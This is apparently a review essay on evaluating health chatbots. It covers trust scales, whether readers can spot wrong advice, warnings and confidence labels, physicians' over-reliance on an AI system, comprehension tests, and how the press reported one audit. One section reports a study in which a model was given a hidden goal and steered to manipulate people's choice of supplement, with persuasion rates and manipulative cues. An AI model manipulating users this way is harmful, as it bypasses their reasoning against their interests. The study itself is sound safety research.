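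To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 British adults one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days and looking after themselves. They then read advice from OpenAI's model o3, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. People answered the statements within each half of the scale very consistently, and their scores had little to do with things it was not meant to measure, such as how hard they found the task.

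The scale predicted what people did much less well. Only 146 participants had first chosen something different from the AI's recommendation and so could switch to it. Among them, the correlation between trust and switching was 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched. For an older questionnaire about automated systems in general, the correlation was 0.24. The margins of error overlap widely, so the new scale's advantage is uncertain. Kopka and colleagues advise researchers to measure behaviour alongside trust whenever they can.

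The correlation also does not distinguish switching to bad advice from switching to good advice. To measure trust calibration, an evaluator would have to give the questionnaire after right answers and after wrong answers, then compare the scores.

*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) describes a 16-item scale for people without expert knowledge, also developed with medical AI in mind. It measures attitudes to AI systems, whereas TAIGHA measures attitudes to one piece of advice. Scores from the two are not interchangeable, because someone who distrusts chatbots in general may still find a particular answer convincing.

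### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

The best-known evidence of misplaced trust comes from *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the rest, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy.

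Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek medical care they didn't need.

This is worrying, although participants apparently trusted the AI somewhat more when it was right, since its accurate answers did better than the doctors' and its inaccurate ones only matched them. The comparison with doctors may also partly reflect style, because language models tend to write longer and more polished answers than busy doctors do.

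The model in the study is now several generations old. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes, though readers might not notice them any more easily. The study also measured ratings and stated intentions, and people who say they would follow advice about an imagined rash may be more careful with a real one.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a more encouraging result. They had 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judge 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten contained accurate advice and five did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted the inaccurate advice about 2 points less, so trust calibration, as defined above, was about 2.

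But participants still made many mistakes. They judged inaccurate advice to be accurate 23% of the time, and accurate advice to be inaccurate 14% of the time. They did worst with the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% accepted as accurate. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, perhaps because most people have had it.

The two studies may disagree because their errors came from different sources. In Shekar's study, the model made its own mistakes, but Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice, which may have made the errors more obvious. Automated fact-checkers also did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. Denecke and Gabarron judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and showed everyone the conversations in the same order. I would therefore treat the 2-point gap as a sign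 that people can spot some bad advice, not as an estimate of how well they do it in general.

A much larger experiment found almost no gap. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg.

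People who had seen a right answer trusted the chatbot more than those who had seen a wrong one, but only by 0.08 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would trust the chatbot more than one from the second about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the difference grew to 1.9 standard deviations and the 52% rose to about 91%. People clearly cared about accuracy but couldn't tell whether an answer was right until they were told.

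That is unsurprising for labetalol, since few people know the dose of a drug they don't take. Both versions of the answer also told the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, but lower trust in a topic helps only if people mainly distrust the wrong answers; otherwise they are being cautious in the same way as Ben.

People may do better at home, where they can look things up. In a separate survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, 96% said they checked AI answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

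### Do warnings and confidence labels help?

Companies usually print a short warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", under the chat window. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 Americans to see either the usual line or a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad health answer. Some sets of cards presented the risks as specific to health, and some also explained how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT and answered questions about trust.

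On an 11-item scale scored from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.13 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how the errors arise had no statistically significant effect.

The researchers had also hoped the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants commented that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

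Zhou and colleagues present the warnings as a way to correct misplaced trust. They note that among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and that the cards brought this group's trust closer to that of better-informed people. Their interpretation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers did not vary the accuracy of the answers and no clinician had checked them. Nobody knows whether 2.73 or 3.13 was closer to the trust those answers deserved. The cards may have made readers better at telling good answers from bad ones, like Carla, or more suspicious of every answer, like Ben.

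People who saw the warning cards became less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred chatbots for company when they felt lonely.

Denecke and Gabarron's survey put disclaimers in the answers, such as a statement that the chatbot cannot diagnose. People were sometimes, but not always, more willing to seek a second opinion when an answer had a disclaimer. The disclaimers varied in wording and appeared alongside different advice, so the survey can't isolate their effect. A tentative tone made little difference, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice.

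A label on each answer could in principle help more than a general warning, because people could use it to decide which answers to doubt. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of label, including "high confidence" or "low confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, and sentences about how much the sources agreed. A comparison group saw no label.

The kind of label made little difference. Plain confidence labels, for example, produced slightly more trust than percentages. The level of confidence shown mattered more. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled "high confidence" at 3.77 and answers labeled "low confidence" at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The confidence level therefore influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer marked "high confidence" would have looked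 roughly as accurate as a right answer marked "low confidence".

The researchers had attached high- and low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. A chatbot whose labels usually matched its accuracy might improve calibration a little, while one that was confidently wrong would make it worse. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if it had been labeled high-confidence.

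Once people knew whether the answer was right, the kind of label no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. This is weak evidence against labels, because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need a label to judge it. A more serious problem is that people disagree about what the labels mean. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

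### When doctors follow wrong advice

Ratings can't show how often people act on wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly, although with doctors rather than patients. Each of 46 physicians who worked in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

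Across the 736 pairs of decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues looked only at cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

- In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right. The physician switched to CORA's answer in 64% of them, so under-reliance was 36%.
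- In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 65% of them, so over-reliance was 35%.

The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would therefore have scored higher on average than these physicians did, but with an over-reliance of 100%. Copying would have turned all 48 of those right answers into wrong ones, instead of 17. It would still look better in an evaluation that reported only accuracy, even though catching the AI's mistakes is a large part of why a doctor checks its answers.

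Citations seemed to make CORA's mistakes harder to catch. When CORA was wrong and the physician thought none of the passages supported its answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the right one in only 8 of 23. Apparent support helped when CORA was right, with 77% of physicians switching to its answer, compared with 34% when no passage seemed to support it.

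These groups are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have read the passages generously because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment that randomly attached good, irrelevant or no citations to answers would separate these explanations.

The improvement in accuracy has a similar weakness, because every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, and some might have corrected themselves on a second look without help. CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind today's best. A stronger model would presumably be wrong less often, so doctors would get less practice at noticing its errors.

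Patients may well rely on wrong answers more than these physicians did, because they know less medicine and often have no first answer to defend. But the study can't show how large the difference is.

### Trust in doctors after using AI

A chatbot's answer can also change what patients think of their doctors. The strongest evidence comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Among patients of the same doctors, the researchers randomly selected half and offered them a chatbot to consult before their appointment. Of those patients, 17% used it.

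The chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

In a smaller survey, patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with the visit, found communication with the doctor less smooth and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Several of these estimates are imprecise. The doctors also thought these patients followed advice less, but found them easier to talk to and better at describing their symptoms.

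Satisfaction and intended compliance are only indirect signs of trust, so these results do not establish that the chatbot damaged it. Hospital records also showed no material change in whether patients kept appointments, bought their medicines or completed their tests. Even a real fall in trust could be justified if it led patients to question unnecessary antibiotics, though it could also lead them to refuse drugs they need. Chen and colleagues do not assess which effect was larger.

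Other studies describe how people compare doctors with AI, but they can't show that using AI changed anyone's trust:

- In a survey reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), average trust as a source of health information was 3.82 out of 5 for physicians, 3.80 for government health agencies, 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines.
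- *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports interviews in which patients checked the chatbot against their physician. They trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't.
- Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. Licensed clinicians kept an advantage in credibility, but people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less so.

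The last result suggests that chatbots may appeal most to people who already distrust doctors. If so, chatbot users could report less trust in doctors in a survey even if the chatbots had no effect on them. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) belongs to a separate line of research on how far patients trust a doctor who uses AI, rather than on what happens when patients use it themselves.

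There is little evidence of lasting effects on trust in clinicians, and even less for health agencies. Chen and colleagues followed patients' treatment for some months and found that the increase in testing persisted while the fall in prescribing faded, but their survey covered only the consultation. To find out whether trust changes lastingly, researchers would need to give a random group of people access to a chatbot and ask everyone, months later, how much they trust their own doctor. They would also need to know how good the doctor's advice had been, because trust in a doctor, like trust in a chatbot, can be judged misplaced only after someone has checked the advice.

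## Do better scores on content mean better understanding?

Tests with readers are slow and expensive. Developers would save a lot of work if they could predict how well people will understand an answer by scoring its text. To check whether they can, researchers need text scores and reader test scores for the same answers, and few studies have both.

Some studies only appear to compare content scores with understanding. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated the same set of answers, written by three models to 30 questions from an online forum. The doctors rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, and the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. The study didn't test what the lay people had understood. Someone who misread an answer could still have found it clear, so the study compared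 only the two groups' opinions of the answers.

Content scores can also conflict with each other. *FactPICO* (2024) evaluates plain-language summaries of medical research by three models that are now old, and describes a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. Alpaca's summaries were the most factual, but they scored lower on simplicity than those of GPT-4 and Llama-2, which added more false information. If simple text is easier to understand, as Guidroz and colleagues' experiment suggests, a developer who picked the most factual model might have picked the one whose summaries readers understood least. This is only a possibility, because *FactPICO* did not test comprehension.

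### Personalised summaries

*ReLay* tested comprehension in 50 Americans without medical training, who each learned about six research reviews. For the first three, they read a plain-language summary by the review's authors or editors. For the other three, they first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the scientific abstract, then read a new summary that the model had tailored to their questions. They answered four comprehension questions after each summary, for a maximum score of 12 in each setting.

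People averaged 9.03 after the expert-written summaries and 9.83 after the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. The group also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including how faithful they seemed to the abstract (4.28 out of 5, against 4.05).

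Ratings and comprehension therefore rose together from one setting to the other. But people who rated the summaries highly understood no more than people who rated them poorly, with correlations of at most 0.08 in either direction. These results are compatible because a rating depends on both the text and the rater's generosity, which cancels out when the same people rate both kinds of summary but not when one person is compared with another.

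The low correlations are a good reason not to assume that a reader who praises a summary has understood it. They are weaker evidence about whether readers understand higher-rated summaries better on average. With only 50 people, a correlation of 0.08 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.35, so the study could easily have missed a weak link like the one Guo and colleagues found.

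The gain of 0.80 has several possible explanations besides personalisation. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped with the personalised ones. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398 for the expert-written ones, and people discussed the abstract with the chatbot before reading them. The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of personalisation.

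A more serious problem is that the prompt for the personalised summaries contained the comprehension questions. It told the model to include whatever a careful reader would need to deduce every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would justify the wrong ones. The question writers had made sure that the expert-written summaries also contained the answers, but the experts who wrote those summaries had never seen the questions. Some of the 0.80 may therefore reflect the model's access to the questions.

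### Were the personalised summaries less accurate?

*ReLay* also includes automated tests of accuracy. Software split each summary into claims and sorted them into those that restated the abstract and those that added background or explanation. A model judge scored the restatements for *faithfulness* by comparing them with the abstract, and the additions for *factuality* by comparing them with five passages from medical research papers. Each claim received 1 if the evidence fully supported it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 otherwise.

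GPT-5.2's factuality score was 0.642 when it wrote for no specific reader. It fell to 0.509 when the prompt included survey details about the reader, such as education, health conditions and familiarity with the topic, and to 0.488 when the prompt presented those details as a short life story. Faithfulness fell much less, from 0.976 to 0.952 with the survey details and to 0.923 with the story. The model still restated the research accurately, and most of the drop in factuality came from material it added.

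A true claim also scores 0 if the five passages are about something else, so a factuality of 0.509 doesn't mean that half the additions were false. The two averages also cover different material, because the prompt without personalisation included an instruction to use only the content of the abstract, while the personalised prompts included one to explain technical terms. The personalised summaries may have contained more explanations that are true but hard to find in five passages.

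More importantly, the study's participants did not read these summaries. The researchers generated them separately, using different prompts from the one used for the comprehension test. Because the higher comprehension and the lower factuality were measured on different texts, the results don't establish the trade-off between effectiveness and safety that *ReLay* presents, though there may well be one. The summaries that helped people could have been more or less accurate than the ones the judge scored. To establish a trade-off, researchers would have to score the factuality of the summaries that participants read.

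The researchers read the chatbot conversations of the five people who scored more than one point lower with the personalised summaries. One person had discussed a review of health programmes in childcare settings. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity, but the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

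Another participant asked about the drugs acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot emphasised that doctors recommend them for children over two, but the test question was about safety in children under two, and the participant picked the older group. A third participant asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, and lost three points after missing questions about how well the treatments worked and what harm they did.

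All three conversations might well have passed a claim-by-claim check. They fit the earlier account of how true sentences mislead, but here someone tested the reader afterwards. The evidence is still thin. The researchers chose these five people because their scores had fallen, and all five had done very well at first, averaging about 11 out of 12, so some decline was likely anyway. People whose scores rose may have had similar conversations.

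### Where a right answer gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, reports a trial that measured the models' knowledge, the answers they gave people and the conclusions people drew. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being in one of ten medical situations, name the conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

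| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full description | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| The model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurs because people don't tell the model everything. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

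The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, is larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at recognising the relevant ones.

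The control group, which used its usual methods, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Using a chatbot therefore left people with a worse idea of what might be wrong than their usual methods would have, which fits the definition of a distorted understanding. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next, and only about 43% of all these decisions were correct.

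Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the ten situations. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model in the same situation, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly correlated with the real people's.

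The three models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at getting missing details from users. Participants also described an illness they had read about, whereas people with real symptoms might know more about them or be more frightened. But even more medical knowledge in a model would not necessarily prevent the second loss. A content measure might predict that loss better if raters judged whether the right condition stood out from the wrong ones, rather than whether the answer included it.

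### Manipulation as process and as outcome

The largest study to measure both what models say and how it affects people is from Google DeepMind, although it covers manipulation, not accuracy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs whenever a model tries to influence someone by bypassing their reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

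Process harm is like a bad content score in that evaluators can look for it in the text. But an evaluator who rates an answer as misleading is only predicting that it will mislead readers, whereas Akbulut and colleagues consider even a failed attempt at manipulation a harm, because it does not respect the person's freedom to reason and decide.

Researchers tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with separate tasks about public policy, finance and health. The 3,189 people in the health task thought they were trying out a health platform. They chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two supplements the researchers had invented. For sleep, one tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had minimal side effects.

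Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the supplements and then marked it again. A third of them turned over cards with invented reviews that favoured one supplement. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the two. Under *explicit steering*, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, they gave it the same goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

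The researchers counted a preference as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement moved at least halfway from their first mark to that supplement's end of the scale. They counted it as reversed if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| What participants used | Preference strengthened | Preference reversed |
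|---|---|---|
| Static cards | 57.7% | 46.3% |
| Model with non-explicit steering | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Model with explicit steering | 58.7% | 55.1% |

Explicit steering reversed more preferences than the cards (odds ratio 1.42, 95% interval 1.11 to 1.82), and non-explicit steering strengthened fewer preferences than the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 0.58 to 0.93). The cards were unusually persuasive in the health task, perhaps because people like reading other customers' reviews. The cards were also one-sided, so these results compare the model with another form of persuasion, not with neutral information or no information.

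None of these changes is an error, because the supplements don't exist and a person who minds grogginess more than lying awake has no reason to prefer the faster tablet. So Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy". They could have measured belief error by also asking, "How many in every 100 users feel groggy the next morning?", because the description gave the correct answer, 30. A model that persuaded people to choose the faster tablet would have distorted their understanding only if it made them forget that number.

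Participants could also give up part of their payment to try the supplement they had chosen. About 10% of each group did so, with no significant difference between groups. Indian participants strengthened their preferences less often than British and American participants but were more willing to pay, so changes in belief also predicted behaviour poorly across countries.

### Did the manipulative tactics work?

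The researchers used a model judge to check responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But these figures come from the public-policy task, the only one for which the researchers had validated the judge.

In that task, explicit steering multiplied the odds that people reversed their view by 2.10 compared with cards, and non-explicit steering multiplied them by 1.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at cues in the text would have called one version of the model more than three times as manipulative as the other, although the two were about equally persuasive.

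Individual cues had mixed associations with changes of mind. People changed their minds in the model's favour less often after conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often after conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of cues and outcomes they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting it.

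The counts are uncertain too. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set the researchers had filled with difficult cases.

In the health task, explicit steering changed significantly more minds than non-explicit steering. The study can't link this difference to manipulative cues, because nobody counted them in the health conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging, and the instructions for explicit steering may have partly overcome this.

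Participants' ratings in the health task are consistent with that explanation, as they were higher when the model's instructions told it to manipulate people (explicit steering). On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the model's knowledge at 3.32 under explicit steering and 2.78 under non-explicit steering, and its helpfulness at 3.16 and 2.71. With about a thousand people in each group, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

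Evaluators still have good reason to count manipulative cues, because process harm is objectionable in itself and because they can do so before a model is released. But the public-policy results are evidence against using the count to predict how many people a model will sway.

### Weighting by the number of readers

The damage from misleading content also depends on how many people read it. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that falsely says liver disease always shows up in blood tests, and 10% of them skip a follow-up appointment because of it. Another 100,000 read an answer that only gives the correct normal range for those tests, and 1% of them skip a follow-up because of it. The true answer causes 1,000 missed appointments and the false one 100, although the false one is ten times as harmful per reader.

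Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made this calculation in 2024 for Facebook, not for AI. They studied links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on the site from January to March 2021. They defined impact as exposure combined with persuasive influence, or in its simplest form:

total impact = the sum, over all links, of (views × change in intention per view)

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains how researchers estimated the change per view. In randomised experiments, they showed people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and asked them whether they intended to get vaccinated. The experiments had 18,725 participants in total, according to Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025). Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility.

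How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health reliably predicted the headline's effect on intentions. The researchers used ratings from the public and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined the predictions with Facebook's view counts.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did the most harm per view, but they received just 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views (0.3%), according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Flagged links lowered the intention to be vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links that were sceptical of vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

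The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, and most people on Facebook probably read only the headline.

The figures for flagged links roughly agree with the experiments. A fall of 0.05 percentage points across 233 million users is equivalent to about 117,000 people giving up their plan to be vaccinated. Over 8.7 million views, that is about 1.3 people for every 100 views, close to the 1.5-point drop in vaccination intentions among people shown false claims.

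Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate by Allen that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged sceptical content. The figure depends on a long chain of estimates. Simply adding up the effects of each exposure means treating someone's tenth alarming headline as if it affected them as much as their first, which would exaggerate the effect of the content people saw most often. The researchers also had to predict the effects of thousands of links from tests of 130.

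The 46-fold difference is between unflagged and flagged links, which is not quite the same as between true and false ones. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so some unflagged links may have contained false statements. If Facebook showed links to fewer people once they were flagged, the 0.3% also partly reflects successful moderation. The experiments also measured intentions, not beliefs. Still, the unflagged links had so many more views that they would probably have the greater total effect even after a large correction.

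### What the calculation would need for AI answers

The first difficulty would be counting views, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, whereas millions of people saw the same Facebook link. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) treats the variability of models' health answers as a problem for auditors. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

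Researchers would therefore have to count types of answer instead of individual texts. They might measure, for example, how often people who ask about a normal liver result receive the range without a warning. Benchmarks can't show this, because their creators choose the questions. That would require a representative sample of real conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those.

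For each common type of answer, researchers would also need an experiment to measure its effect, with a comparison group that reads whatever people would otherwise have found. The choice of participants matters more here than it did for Facebook, because a vaccine headline was relevant to almost any adult in early 2021, while the reference range for a liver test matters mainly to people who have a test result. Those people may react quite differently from paid volunteers who imagine having one.

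The answer readers get also depends partly on how they ask. Someone already convinced that a lump is lymphoma is more likely to ask for the best treatments, and so to get an answer that accepts the assumption. An experiment on people who don't hold that belief could not show whether the answer maintains it. Researchers would have to measure the effect separately for each way of asking, then weight each result by how many people ask that way.

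The Facebook study also had the advantage of measuring a single outcome. Health answers affect decisions about thousands of tests, drugs and symptoms, and the harm from a missed liver appointment can't simply be added to the harm from an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Starting with one decision at a time would be easier. The total should also include the good that answers do, because a chatbot that misleads some people about their liver results may persuade others to see a doctor in time.

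Finally, researchers can test only a small fraction of answers on people, so they would need a content score to predict the effects of the rest. For vaccine headlines, a rating of implied harm predicted effects well. No content measure in the studies by Bean and colleagues or by Akbulut and colleagues predicted them nearly as well, but neither study tried the equivalent, which would be to rate how strongly an answer suggests a particular wrong conclusion, such as "my liver is healthy".

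The 46-fold difference should not be applied to AI. Flagged falsehoods were rare on Facebook, but even the most accurate models in Zhao and colleagues' test made a false claim in 6% of their answers. Today's models probably make fewer errors, and many of those may be trivial, but the errors appear in the same answers as true statements, in the same tone. False claims could therefore account for a much larger share of the total harm than they did on Facebook.

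## How should the two kinds of result be compared and reported?

Scores for answers and scores for readers both tend to be percentages, which makes them look easier to compare than they are. In the earlier example, a chatbot's answers each contain 20 claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being false, so 33% of answers contain at least one false claim. If each conversation consists of three answers, 70% of conversations contain at least one false claim. If one in ten people who receive a false claim come to believe it, 7% of users leave with a new false belief. These four figures describe the same chatbot, but they are percentages of claims, answers, conversations and users, respectively.

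The baselines differ too. Evaluators compare an answer with the medical evidence, so the ideal number of false claims is zero. They compare readers with similar people who didn't see the answer, who may also be badly informed. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) contrasts two results from the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which the models alone were right almost 95% of the time and people using them were right less than 35% of the time.

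Using a chatbot accounts for only about 13 points of the 60-point gap, because by the odds ratio given earlier, the control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases. The rest of the gap is the difference between what a model can do with a full description and what people manage by their usual methods.

Scores also depend on how much patient information the questions include. Eickhoff describes a test in which 21 models failed more than 80% of the time to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses when given only basic details, such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Their accuracy rose above 90% when they were given examination findings and laboratory results.

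### How the press reported one audit

News reports on the BMJ Open audit by Tiller and colleagues confused several of these things. Of the 250 answers, the experts rated 75 as somewhat problematic and 49 as highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm.

The headline on Eickhoff's article called half the answers "wrong", which suggests false statements, but raters could also mark an answer down for omissions or false balance. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) explained "somewhat problematic" as lacking full context. If that is right, most of the 124 problematic answers may have contained nothing false. But the audit's published definition doesn't divide the categories that way, so nobody can calculate a rate of false statements from them.

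Another headline, in The Spokesman-Review, was *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. "Misleading" describes the result better than "wrong", because the raters judged what a reader might do, although no reader took part. "50% of the time" is less accurate, because it presents a share of test answers as a rate for everyday use. The article also doesn't mention that the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice.

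A fraction also means something different when a writer changes what it is a fraction of. The 49 highly problematic answers were 1 in 5 of all the answers and 2 in 5 of the problematic ones, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 1 in 5 of the wrong answers were dangerous. Someone who took the article literally would expect about 25 dangerous answers, half the real number.

Even the publisher's press release seems to contain a mistake of this kind. BMJ Group reported that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, whereas Eickhoff gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree. The audit's own statistics support Eickhoff. If the five chatbots had been equally good, each would have given about 9.8 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The audit reports how far Grok was from that number as a z-score:

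z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard error

The standard error is about 2.51. A count of 15 highly problematic answers gives a z-score of 2.07, the figure in the audit's abstract, while a count of 29 would give 7.6. So about 30% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, not 58%.

Eickhoff says that the questions were adversarial and that the results probably overstate the errors neutral wording would produce. He then argues that the test, if anything, reflects how people really use chatbots, because most health questions are open-ended and not carefully worded. He has a point about open questions, which led to highly problematic answers 32% of the time, compared with 7% for closed ones. The audit used equal numbers of each, and 19.6% of all answers were highly problematic. If 90% of ordinary questions are open, that rate would rise to about 29.5%.

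But the open questions were also meant to provoke bad advice. One question in the audit was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes it has any. Adjusting for the share of open questions can't correct for how leading they were, so the rate for ordinary use could be higher or lower than the audit's.

Some reports were more careful. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, wrote that a fifth of answers "in test" were "highly problematic", which keeps both the audit's category and the test setting. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* also kept the audit's word "problematic" and explained that the questions were designed to put pressure on the chatbots. A short headline can also be accurate, for example "Experts fault half of chatbots' answers to tricky health questions".

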